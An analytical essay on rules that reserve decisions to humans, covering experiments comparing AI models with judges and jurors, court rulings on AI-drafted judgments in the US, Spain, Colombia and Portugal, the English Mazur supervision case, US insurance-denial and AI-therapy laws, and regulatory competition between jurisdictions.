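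In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The file had four versions, which varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or departed from it. Only about eight judges read each version.

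Sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried to make it behave more like a judge, for example by telling it to consider sympathy or asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Posner and Saran had Claude write and then edited, reports that GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

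Their newer paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tests GPT-5 on a case that 61 federal judges had decided. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry* describes the set-up. A driver giving a friend a lift has an accident that injures the friend, and the court must choose which state's law applies. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law governing that choice was a fixed rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52 percent of the time for the judges.

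"Correct" here means that the answer followed the law as the researchers understood it. A flexible standard leaves judges some discretion, so not every departure from the expected answer is a mistake. But some judges also got facts or law wrong, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

Posner still prefers human judges. In the lecture he noted that law students apply the law as rigidly as AI does, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran suggest that experienced judges depart from the strict law because they have learned when it produces injustice. Their experiments show that judges respond to sympathy, but they don't test this explanation or show that the response improves decisions. A defendant whom judges dislike is worse off because of their flexibility, and might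 reasonably choose GPT-5 instead.

The better argument for human judges is that some of them will resist an unjust law. When a statute produces cruel results, these judges will read it narrowly or find an exception, and their resistance may alert the legislature. A model that always follows the law would apply the statute despite the cruel results.

Other studies found machines more uniform than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who passed sentence in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. That would be an improvement for defendants whose sentence now depends on which judge they get, provided the models' typical sentence is fair. The researchers used the judges' average as their benchmark because nobody knows the right sentence.

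*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which courts often have to decide. The models broadly agreed with people, but their answers varied less than people's, they sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule, and they tended to favour the government and corporations more than people did. If a whole court relied on one model that favoured landlords, every tenant would face the same bias. Huq's right would help by letting tenants demand that someone measure the bias.

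Posner also objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its answer, though he accepts that the same is often true of judges. He said in the lecture that when a case could go either way, he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### Drafts by clerks and by the winning side

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that any person or computer can put words on a page, but that legal interpretation takes "something more," which supporters of AI have not explained. This extra element is also hard to identify in human courts, because many judges sign opinions that other people wrote.

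American federal judges hire law clerks, usually recent graduates who stay for a year or two. In many chambers the judge decides who wins, a clerk writes the first draft of the opinion, and the judge edits it. How much the judge contributes varies widely. The historian David Garrow studied the papers of Supreme Court justice Harry Blackmun and concluded in 2005 that Blackmun had left far too much to his clerks. Some former clerks disagreed, but the dispute did not affect the legal force of Blackmun's opinions.

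Some judges sign decisions drafted by the winning side's lawyers. The Supreme Court considered this practice in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Phyllis Anderson, a schoolteacher, had applied to run a North Carolina city's recreation programme and lost the job to a 24-year-old man. After a trial, the judge announced in a short memorandum that she had proved sex discrimination, and asked her lawyer to draft the detailed findings. The city objected to the draft at length, and the judge made changes before he issued his decision.

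The Supreme Court criticised judges who copy the winning side's proposed findings word for word. But it held that even when a judge adopts findings this way, "the findings are those of the court," so an appeal court can overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.

A Georgia death penalty case shows the danger of this rule. Without telling the prisoner's lawyers, a state judge asked the prosecution's lawyers to write the order rejecting the prisoner's challenge. The judge then signed their draft word for word, although it recounted evidence from a witness who didn't exist. In 2010 the Supreme Court sent the case, *Jefferson v. Upton*, back to a lower court, which had presumed the findings correct without properly considering how the judge had produced them.

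Signed rulings therefore contained invented evidence before ChatGPT existed. But Anderson's opponents knew who had drafted the findings and could object before the judge adopted them. Litigants rarely get that chance when an AI or a clerk writes the draft.

### The US rulings withdrawn in 2025

The two federal judges whom the US Senate investigated had withdrawn their rulings in July 2025, after lawyers found errors in them. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss shareholders' claims against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the results of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had paused a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order misquoted the law and named people who had nothing to do with the case.

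Both judges explained in letters to Senator Charles Grassley, released that October, that the AI text had come from their staff. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, and a clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both rulings went out before the usual checks. A rule that covers only a judge's own use of AI would not have covered either case, because the judges had signed staff drafts written partly by AI.

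Wingate responded by requiring a second clerk to check each draft and attach printed copies of the cases it cites. That should catch nonexistent cases, but it would be less likely to catch a draft that cites only real cases and leaves the losing side's best point out of its summary of the evidence.

### Rules in the EU and Colombia

Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act permits AI tools to support judges but not to replace them, and adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity." Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but don't impose duties on their own. "Human-driven" is also looser than "made by a human." The Act's binding rules for high-risk systems cover judges' research tools, but don't specify what happens to a ruling if the judge let a tool decide it.

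In January 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that an autistic child's family should not have to pay fees for his treatment. He included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court held in judgment T-323/2024 that Padilla had not violated the right to due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot.

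The court also held that AI must not replace a judge in assessing evidence or reasoning about the law, and that judges must disclose their use of AI and verify its output. It told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which the council did that December. The court could review Padilla's use of ChatGPT because he had been open about it. But although his ruling presented ChatGPT's answers as extra support for a conclusion it had already explained, that doesn't prove he reached the conclusion before consulting ChatGPT. The Argentine judges in the Chubut case had even less evidence of how their colleague had reached a decision, because the colleague hadn't meant to reveal anything.

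### Spain's Instruction 2/2026

Spain's rules are more detailed. The council that governs the country's judges, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, issued them in January 2026 as *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial*. They distinguish between official tools, which the justice authorities or the council supply, and all others, such as a judge's own ChatGPT account.

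| Tool | A judge may | A judge may not |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Search for law and precedents; organise and summarise case files; generate a draft ruling and review it in full | Leave the decision, the evidence or the interpretation of law to the tool; add AI text to a ruling without a full personal review |
| Any other | Summarise, translate or analyse material from public sources for study | Enter any information from a case; use it to draft a ruling |

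The judge must give any draft a "personal, complete and critical" review and remains solely responsible for the ruling. The software may produce a draft only when the judge asks, which prevents a court administration from attaching a proposed ruling to every new file and making approval the default. The judge must also be free to change all of the draft. A judge who breaks the rules can face discipline under the law on the judiciary.

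The instruction bars judges from using AI results that "directly or indirectly" condition their freedom of judgment, which is hard to apply. Any useful draft influences its reader, so a literal reading would forbid the drafts that another article allows. The instruction also sets no minimum time for a complete review and doesn't require judges to tell the parties that they used AI. Official tools must keep a record of their operations as a data security measure. That record might show that a judge approved a 30-page draft after four minutes, but the instruction gives the losing side no right to see it.

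Andrés Montalbán Losada, a judge in Murcia who uses these tools daily, considers the image of a machine handing down sentences a cliché. In *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial* (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026), he warns that judges may, almost without noticing, end up signing decisions they did not really author, because software selects the sources and ranks the arguments before they start. In the same issue, Sandra Piñeiro Vilas proposes extending judicial independence to include "cognitive independence." A judge would need to be able to form her own view, understand why the software recommends something, and depart from it. The Spanish instruction already requires this of judges in general terms, but it provides no way to test whether they comply.

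### What the fined Spanish judge did wrong

In April 2026 the disciplinary commission of Spain's judicial council fined a provincial court judge €1,000 after he drafted a ruling with ChatGPT (OECD, *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence*). He had uploaded the case file, asked the chatbot questions and forgotten to delete them from the text. He had also presented the draft to the other judges on his panel as his own analysis, according to The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026).

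The official who brought the disciplinary case, Ricardo Gonzalo Conde, argued that the judge had evaded his judicial function and produced a ruling that only appeared to be reasoned, apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026) reports. He asked for a 15-day suspension and a €501 fine. Prosecutors thought the judge had committed no offence at all. (As late as 16 May, apd.cat still described the case as undecided.)

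By a majority, the commission found the judge guilty of revealing case information outside official channels, a serious offence under Article 418.8 of the law on the judiciary, because he had disclosed it to a commercial chatbot. It rejected the graver charge of inexcusable ignorance of his duties and concluded that he had used ChatGPT "as aid and complement, but not as a substitute for judicial functions." ZOL FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia* points out that the provision behind the fine doesn't mention AI.

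The fine therefore protects the confidentiality of case files but does not ensure that a human makes the decision. The judge would have committed the same offence if he had emailed the file to a friend, considered her advice and written every word of the decision himself. If he had used an official tool and signed its draft unread, he would have disclosed nothing. The new instruction forbids signing a draft unread, but a disciplinary body would still have to prove that he hadn't reviewed it, and would seldom have prompts left in the text as evidence.

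The fine also didn't determine whether the ruling was valid. Spain has no procedural rule on what happens to a judgment when the judge used AI improperly to produce it, according to El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, a forum of legal specialists from November 2026. In Portugal, the judicial council opened disciplinary proceedings against judges of the Lisbon Court of Appeal over a ruling that cited invented laws and cases, as OECD's *Portuguese Judge Disciplined for Using AI to Draft Court Ruling* (2025) notes. It is much easier to prove that a ruling cites invented laws than to prove that a judge failed to think. The Portuguese council now recommends that judges declare in the ruling whether they used AI.

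### Why juries are different

US federal law requires jurors to be adult citizens who have lived in the court's district for a year and can read, write, speak and understand English. People with a serious criminal charge pending usually can't serve. The statute doesn't explicitly require jurors to be human, but its requirements, like those for members of Congress, make sense only for people.

Jurors in an ordinary American or English criminal trial hear the evidence, discuss it in private and announce whether the defendant is guilty of each charge. They give no reasons, so there is no opinion for software to draft. They also have little reason to depend on drafts as judges and officials do, because they hear one case, have no backlog, and can acquit with no more work than it takes to convict. For serious crimes in the United States, a conviction requires every juror to agree, so one juror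 who has paid attention can prevent it.

In Spain, jurors in criminal trials must briefly explain which evidence convinced them. They may ask a court official for help, but only with writing up the record. Spanish lawmakers evidently saw that someone who helps a jury write its reasons could influence those reasons.

Because juries don't give reasons, outside influence is also harder to detect. Judges tell jurors not to research the case, which rules out asking a chatbot. In England, a juror who researches the case commits a crime with a maximum sentence of two years. An English court jailed a juror, Theodora Dallas, for six months in 2012 after she looked up a defendant's past online. The court found out because she told the other jurors and one of them reported it. A juror who asks a chatbot at home whether the fingerprint evidence is reliable, and tells nobody, would probably not be caught.

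American courts can hear evidence that outside information reached a jury. But jurors generally can't testify about how it affected their thinking, for much the same reason that courts protect a judge's deliberations. So a trial judge who learns that a juror consulted ChatGPT must estimate whether its answer would have influenced a typical juror.

### AI jurors

In October 2025 the University of North Carolina's law school held a mock trial with three AI jurors: ChatGPT, Grok and Claude. The organisers set it in a future where a fictional law allowed AI juries. The chatbots received a running transcript of the trial of "Henry Justus," a Black high school student accused of robbery, and then deliberated in front of an audience. Critics on a panel afterwards pointed out that the chatbots couldn't see the witnesses. Newer systems can process video, which would partly meet that objection. Brennan-Marquez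 and Henderson, whose main example was the criminal jury, would still object because none of the three jurors could ever be in the student's position.

NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that in simulated sexual assault cases, GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more consistent than human jurors and needed stronger evidence to convict. The models also showed the same psychological biases as people. A higher threshold for conviction protects innocent defendants but lets more guilty ones go free, so whether it is an improvement depends on how many of each there are.

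Twelve copies of one model would also make a poor jury, even if each copy were a good juror, because they would tend to miss the same things, as the forecasting agents built on one model did. Their verdict would be unanimous, but their agreement would be much weaker evidence that the verdict was right than agreement among twelve different people.

### Taking decisions away from the jury

Software would struggle to take over a jury's work from inside the jury room, but other people control much of what reaches the jurors. Lawyers choose the evidence, and may use AI to sort thousands of messages and pick forty to show them. Prosecutors choose the charges, which makes them agenda-setters in Romer and Rosenthal's sense. If jurors think a defendant committed a minor assault but can only convict him of a serious one or acquit him, some will convict him of the serious one. The US Supreme Court recognised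 this danger in 1973, and defendants can often ask the judge to offer the jury a lesser charge.

Most cases never reach a jury. In 2018 about 90 percent of defendants in US federal criminal cases pleaded guilty and only 2 percent went to trial. Many who pleaded guilty had negotiated with a prosecutor who could threaten a much longer sentence after a trial. Trials became rare over decades even though the Constitution still guaranteed the right to a jury and jurors kept their full authority over the cases they heard. In England and Wales, where courts have a large backlog, the government proposed in December 2025 to let judges sitting alone try many cases that juries now hear.

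AI could raise or lower the number of jury trials. Cheaper preparation would help defendants who now plead guilty because they can't afford a trial. But if both sides trusted software that predicted the verdict, they would have less reason to go to trial, and the prediction would settle the case without a jury hearing it.

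## Licensed professionals: when supervised work still counts as the professional's own

Like judges and jurors, millions of doctors, lawyers, pharmacists and engineers work under human-only rules. Licensing laws create reserved activities, such as prescribing drugs or starting a lawsuit, that only licence-holders may carry out. A licence-holder is usually a named human who has passed exams and whom a regulator can suspend. She is also liable for the work and often must carry insurance, so a client who loses money through her mistakes knows whom to sue and has some chance of recovering it.

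In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities. They include speaking for a client in court and "the conduct of litigation", which covers starting a case and taking formal steps in it, such as serving documents. Carrying on a reserved activity without being entitled to is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Legal advice is not on the list, so a tenant may lawfully get advice from a neighbour or a chatbot on whether her eviction notice is valid.

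Solicitors have long delegated much of their reserved work to clerks. The Act doesn't specify how much they can delegate before the work no longer counts as their own, and two English courts gave opposite answers between September 2025 and March 2026.

### The Mazur litigation

In 2023 Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart hired the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, then refused to pay its bill of about £54,000. The firm hired Goldsmith Bowers, a debt-recovery practice, to sue them. Peter Middleton, the practice's "Head of Commercial Litigation", took the client's instructions, drafted the claim, submitted it through the court's online system and served the later documents. He also drafted a witness statement for Robert Ashall, the solicitor who supervised him.

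Middleton had no practising certificate. He had been a solicitor until his suspension in 2008, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) allowed Goldsmith Bowers to employ him under Ashall's supervision. The two men spoke regularly about individual cases and met face to face every month.

Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, argued that Middleton was conducting litigation unlawfully. A county court judge disagreed, partly because the SRA had written that Middleton was entitled to do what he had done, and ordered Mazur and Stuart to pay £10,653 in costs. They appealed to the High Court and won. In *Julia Mazur & Ors v Charles Russell Speechlys LLP* (2025), Mr Justice Sheldon held that an unauthorised employee may support a solicitor in conducting litigation but may not conduct it himself, even under supervision. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, had argued for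 this distinction, as had the SRA, which had abandoned the position in its letter. Sheldon did not decide whether Middleton had conducted litigation or only supported it.

The ruling threatened a common way of working. Law centres, which give free legal help to poorer people, can have up to five caseworkers per solicitor. Most of the roughly 17,500 chartered legal executives, lawyers who qualify by a different route from solicitors, were not authorised to conduct litigation. More than 750 obtained authorisation in the next six months, according to CILEX Regulation's *CRL statement* (2026).

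The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 31 March 2026, in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026). Sir Colin Birss, the judge who uses AI to check his own judgments, wrote the main opinion and divided the offence into two parts. "Conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, and to "carry on" that conduct means to direct, control and be responsible for them. A solicitor who keeps that responsibility is the one carrying on the litigation, and a clerk who performs the tasks on her behalf commits no offence.

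The other side made a concession that supported this reading. The Law Society first argued that a solicitor had to approve every claim before it went out, even if a deadline was about to expire and nobody could reach her. The SRA then accepted that staff could start simple debt claims by following detailed flow charts, even though the solicitor might not know a particular claim existed. The legal executives' institute replied that if a clerk can lawfully start a claim the solicitor has never seen, the offence must depend on who is responsible for the work rather than who does it.

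Birss also relied on two older House of Lords decisions. In 1883 the House allowed solicitors to send law stationers to the probate registry on their behalf. In 1940 it made a solicitor pay costs for misconduct in a case he had left to his clerk while he was away for several weeks at a time. The best argument against Birss's reading is that the Act expressly exempts supervised staff doing probate and property work but has no such exemption for litigation. He accepted that this might mean Parliament wanted a stricter rule for litigation. But he thought it unsafe to draw conclusions about one reserved activity from the drafting of another, and he found no sign that Parliament had meant to end a practice it knew about.

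### What the solicitor still has to do

Under the Court of Appeal's ruling, the solicitor must remain responsible for each formal step and for the professional duties behind it, such as acting independently and in the client's best interests. She must also arrange "proper direction, management, supervision and control". How much supervision she must arrange depends on the work. In some cases she has to approve a step before anyone takes it, but in routine ones regular meetings and reading a sample of the files may be enough.

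A professional who checks only a sample of the work can miss most of the serious errors. Suppose a solicitor is responsible for 1,000 debt claims a month, 20 of which contain a serious error, and she reads 50 at random. On average she will find one of the 20 errors, and in about one month in three she will find none.

Lady Justice Andrews agreed with Birss but warned that if the solicitor's responsibility exists only on paper, the unauthorised person doing the work commits an offence. The question in each case is whether that person is "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual." The institute itself accepted that a solicitor could remain responsible during a week's holiday but not during a year's sabbatical.

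Coupland (2026) confirmed that there was no further appeal in *Mazur*. The court left the details of supervision to regulators, and in June the SRA expanded its guidance from nine pages to 24. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* describes an example of inadequate supervision, in which a solicitor with her own cases supervises ten paralegals but reviews their work only every few months. Solicitors can direct work either case by case or through a fixed process that refers unusual problems to them.

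This test demands more than a signature, and it is easier to check than whether a judge thought about a ruling. The law firm Bevan Brittan (2026) advises litigation teams to keep records of who approved which decisions and what triggers a referral to a supervisor. A regulator can inspect those records without asking anyone to recall what they were thinking. But the records could still consist of a year of approvals given without reading the work. Bevan Brittan also notes earlier authority that a breach doesn't invalidate the court proceedings, so a client need not lose a good claim because her lawyers broke the rule.

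### Whether the reasoning covers software

The Court of Appeal considered only human staff, but its reasoning could easily extend to software. If carrying on litigation means being responsible for it, a solicitor who directs and checks a drafting system has at least as good a claim to be carrying it on as Ashall had when Middleton did the drafting.

But a clerk is also a person with duties. The SRA can make rules for a solicitor's employees, and a clerk who takes over a case risks prison under the test in Andrews's warning. He can also refuse to file a claim he thinks is dishonest. Software faces no penalty, so if it takes over a case, only the people around it can be held responsible. The SRA could discipline the solicitor for poor supervision, but the penalties that give a clerk his own reason to stay within his role would have no effect on the software.

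Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, suggests that when a system picks the next procedural step, writes the document and files it with only nominal review, the solicitor may be "merely absorbing responsibility for a process driven elsewhere." The client would still have someone to sue, which is one purpose of a human-only rule, but the solicitor would have very little real authority.

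In 2018 the Court of Appeal held that a consultancy without authorisation could not lawfully serve a claim for a client who had no solicitor, because it had taken responsibility for a formal step in the litigation. By the same reasoning, a technology company might not be allowed to file claims for the public. People may conduct their own cases, however, and may presumably use software to write the documents. If an AI agent also files them, a court would have to decide whether the litigant used a tool or the company conducted her litigation.

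### Garfield

The SRA had already authorised Garfield, a law firm built around AI, in a decision announced in May 2025. The firm helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same insurance as other law firms. The SRA said that the system would take each step only with the client's approval and would not propose case law, which language models sometimes invent.

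Garfield's founder, Philip Young, wrote after the High Court's ruling that the software "is not a person within the meaning of the Legal Services Act" and so can't conduct litigation. He also relied on supervision. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports that a solicitor, then Young himself, checked each document before it went out, and that he planned to recruit more solicitors if the volume became too much for him. Much of the work is unreserved, because 70 to 80 percent of the letters Garfield sends before a claim lead to payment or some other resolution.

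For a Channel 4 documentary, Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared a claim for a builder who was owed £4,500. The trainee's work took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax. Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know who had prepared which documents, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information. The builder said he would choose the AI.

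One claim is little evidence about quality, but the price difference matters to people with small debts. The trainee's fee would be 24 percent of what the builder was owed, compared with less than 3 percent for Garfield, so some businesses that would otherwise write off a debt could afford to pursue it. The human check limits the savings. If checking a document takes five minutes, one solicitor can check 96 in an eight-hour day. If regulators let solicitors supervise routine AI work by sampling, as the Court of Appeal allows for routine work by staff, that limit would largely disappear, but clients could no longer be sure that a human had read their particular claim.

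The SRA's June guidance requires an authorised individual to remain accountable for AI-assisted work. California's SB 574 similarly relies on lawyers to verify AI output. Neither specifies how much of that output a lawyer can leave unread when the system is usually right.

### Insurance denials that need a clinician

In health law, several American states have moved in the opposite direction from the Court of Appeal. After reports that Cigna was denying claims in batches, they began to specify more closely what a human reviewer has to do.

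California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may help with the review but may not make the decision. It must not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators can inspect it.

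Arizona's H.B. 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This includes colleagues as well as software, so an insurer can't avoid the rule by having a nurse copy the software's recommendation.

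Georgia's Act 411 of 2026 also bars insurers from making a final denial without a human clinician. A patient may still give up before a final denial, after an early refusal or a long wait. California's ban on software that delays care directly addresses the wait.

A process like Cigna's would breach the California and Arizona laws, because a doctor can't consider a patient's history or exercise independent judgment in 1.2 seconds. A two-minute review would be harder to judge, because the doctor might have opened the history but read only the passage that the software highlighted. Neither law sets a minimum time, so a patient would have to show that the review was inadequate, and the insurer would hold most of the evidence.

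All three laws apply to refusals, so insurers can still use software to approve treatment quickly. This puts human judgment where a mistake harms the patient most. Insurers also have a reason to approve cheap treatments automatically, since each refusal now takes a clinician's time. This may increase spending on unnecessary care, which other policyholders pay for through their premiums.

### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

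Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. A professional may use AI for administration and some supporting work, such as record-keeping, but remains responsible for all of that work. AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently, detect clients' emotions or communicate with clients in a therapeutic way. It may draft treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

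Under the insurance laws, software may do most of the preparation as long as a clinician decides. In Illinois, a therapist can't hand a session to a chatbot even if she reads every transcript afterwards. The rules differ because an insurer's doctor can stop a bad refusal before it reaches the patient. But in therapy the conversation is the treatment, so a harmful reply has already affected the patient by the time the therapist reads it.

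The ban could also keep useful treatment from people who have no therapist. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth, participants with depression who used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, reported that their symptoms fell by 51 percent on average. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as a human therapist, and the researchers monitored its messages for safety. But many patients are also waiting for treatment. Illinois exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so people can still discuss their depression with a general chatbot that nobody has tested for treating it, but a company can't offer them a tested one as treatment.

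### The cost where AI does better

A human-only rule does little harm if humans do the work better than AI or about as well. In diagnosis, it is becoming doubtful that they do. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians, who could use reference materials. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physicians in 36 percent. In more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

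In the simulated cases, the system and the physicians asked questions and ordered tests, but nobody examined a frightened patient, noticed her limp or had to persuade her to come back. Generalists would also normally refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist. The emergency cases are therefore a better guide to what might be lost under a licensing rule, though the size of the gap in a real hospital could be quite different.

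Suppose the same scores held for 100 real patients and a physician had to approve each diagnosis. The system would get 80 right and 20 wrong. If she corrected half of its mistakes, wrongly overruling it more than ten times would make the results worse than the system's alone. But a physician who gets 47 right by herself would have been wrong in at least 33 of the 80 cases the system got right. To improve on the system, she would have to give up her own view in most of those cases and still keep it when the system was wrong. The clinicians in Selin Everett's trial evidently found this hard, since they also did worse with AI than the AI did alone.

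Defenders of licensing can reply that a licence provides more than accuracy. An injured patient can sue the doctor, whose insurer can pay, and a regulator can stop a dangerous doctor from treating anyone else. Patients may also tell a doctor things they would hide from a company's software, because she has a duty of confidentiality and a career to lose. A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient less if they don't trust it enough to take the medicine.

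These are good reasons to make someone answerable, but they don't all require that person to repeat or approve the diagnosis. A legislature could make the developer or hospital strictly liable for an AI system's errors, require insurance and let a regulator withdraw the system. This would probably compensate patients better than blaming a doctor who had two minutes to check. Trust is harder to secure by law. Patients may come to trust AI systems that get good results, as they have other medical technology. If they still want a human even when they know the machine is more accurate, they could choose one without a law that makes the choice for everyone.

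### Whether licences protect incomes

Economists have long suspected that professions support licensing because it keeps out competitors. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that American workers with a licence earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without one. Some of that difference may reflect skill that the survey didn't measure. A more direct example is North Carolina's state dental board, which was dominated by practising dentists and told non-dentists to stop offering cheap teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from competition law.

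England's list of reserved activities doesn't look like the result of a careful assessment of risk either. Stephen Mayson, a law professor quoted by Nelson in the *New Law Journal*, calls the six activities "historical anachronisms" that often came out of "political bartering". A person needs a licence to issue a simple debt claim but not to give legal advice, even though bad advice can be disastrous.

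The professions' behaviour in these disputes only partly fits the charge. The Law Society's position in the Mazur case would have reserved more work for solicitors, but it would also have raised costs for the many who employ clerks, and an association of personal injury lawyers opposed it. Doctors' groups supported the California and Arizona insurance laws. Their members gain when insurers refuse fewer treatments, but so do the patients who need those treatments.

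One way to tell whether a rule protects the public or professionals' incomes is to ask whether a better or cheaper provider could ever qualify. Utah, in its prescribing pilot, is trying a rule that lets an AI system do reserved work after it passes tests and its owner takes on liability. Such a rule protects a profession less than one that excludes every AI system regardless of results. A total exclusion needs a justification that would hold even if AI were clearly better, such as keeping enough people in practice to take the work back.

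Letting professionals supervise AI may not keep many of them employed. A solicitor who works 1,800 hours a year and spends four hours on each claim can prepare 450. If she instead checks AI drafts for five minutes each, she can take responsibility for 21,600. Unless people bring 48 times as many claims, most of her colleagues will have to find other work, and the few who remain will hold licences worth far more than before.

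## How competition between jurisdictions could erode the rules

If a law makes a business pay a human to check a machine's work, the business has a reason to look for a place without that law. Governments may relax their rules to keep businesses from leaving, or relax them first to attract businesses from elsewhere. This is called regulatory competition. Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether it makes laws better or worse, and much of their evidence comes from American company law.

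### From choosing a suburb to choosing a company law

The theory began as an argument for competition. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) argued that local governments can learn which services people are willing to pay for from where they choose to live, even though each person has a reason to understate what they want in order to avoid the tax. A family with children picks a suburb that spends heavily on schools, while someone else picks a town with a golf course.

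One of Tiebout's examples resembles a human-only rule. Lifeguards across the country organise and win higher wages, so taxes rise in towns with beaches. Residents who care little about beaches must weigh the tax they would save against the cost of moving. If enough of them leave, the country will employ fewer lifeguards, although no town has voted to do without them.

Tiebout assumed that people move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and live on dividends, so no job ties them down. He also assumed that one town's services don't affect its neighbours. Few people live like this, but American companies come close. Each state writes its own company law, and a company's internal affairs follow the law of the state where it is registered, even if all its offices are elsewhere. A company can switch to another state's law by filing papers.

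Most of the largest listed US companies are registered in Delaware, a state of about a million people. Their fees averaged 17 percent of the state's tax revenue from 1966 to 2000, according to *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014). In 1974 William Cary, a former head of the US securities regulator, called the result a "race for the bottom." He argued that because managers choose where to register, Delaware wrote laws that favored them at shareholders' expense.

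Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would notice if a state's law served them badly. A company under such a law would pay more for capital and its share price would fall, so a rival could buy it and dismiss the managers. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose states whose laws were good for shareholders, and states would compete to offer such laws.

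The evidence has not settled whether competition between US states for incorporations helps or harms shareholders. Romano concludes that it has made them better off overall. In 2001 Robert Daines found that companies incorporated in Delaware were worth more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that this held only for small companies and only until 1996.

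Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar denied in 2002 that states compete, because hardly any had tried to copy Delaware's specialised court or its high fees. Romano answers that most states compete defensively, revising their laws when local companies start leaving for Delaware, and that Delaware watches those revisions. Recent events support Romano. Tesla moved its registration to Texas in June 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. In March 2025, with other companies leaving or threatening to, Delaware made it easier for controlling shareholders to defend deals with their own companies.

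Cary and Winter disagreed about how competition affects shareholders, but human-only rules mostly protect other people. Romano's view that company law has no significant effects on outsiders is hard to accept for a rule about who may run a company, because a customer or neighbour whom the company harms may want a human to hold responsible. If software runs a company profitably by cheating customers who can't trace anyone, its investors have no reason to sell. So even if Winter was right about shareholders, pressure from investors would do little to protect outsiders.

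### When a jurisdiction would drop its rule

Competition can erode a human-only rule if the activity can move, the human requirement is burdensome, and other places recognise the result. English marriage law faced similar conditions in the eighteenth century. From 1754 people under 21 generally needed a parent's consent to marry in England. Scotland had no such requirement, and English courts recognised Scottish marriages, so couples eloped to Gretna Green, just across the border. England nevertheless kept its rule, presumably because few couples could make the journey. In 1856 Parliament discouraged these elopements by requiring one of the couple to have lived in Scotland for three weeks before the wedding.

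A simple test captures the choice. Let V be the value a jurisdiction places on its rule, R the business that the rule covers, and m the share of that business that would leave because of it. The jurisdiction keeps the rule as long as

V > mR.

Suppose V is 10 and R is 100. If 5 percent of the business would leave (m = 0.05), the jurisdiction would lose 5, which is less than V, so it would keep the rule. If 30 percent would leave (m = 0.30), it would lose 30 and would drop the rule. The turning point is 10 percent, where the loss equals V.

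When a jurisdiction decides whether to keep a rule that reserves decisions to humans, it weighs the revenue at stake against only the harm it cares about. Delaware earns a great deal from companies whose customers and workers mostly live elsewhere, so it has a lot of revenue at stake and may care about little of the harm. Small places that sell registrations to outsiders are therefore likely to relax their rules first.

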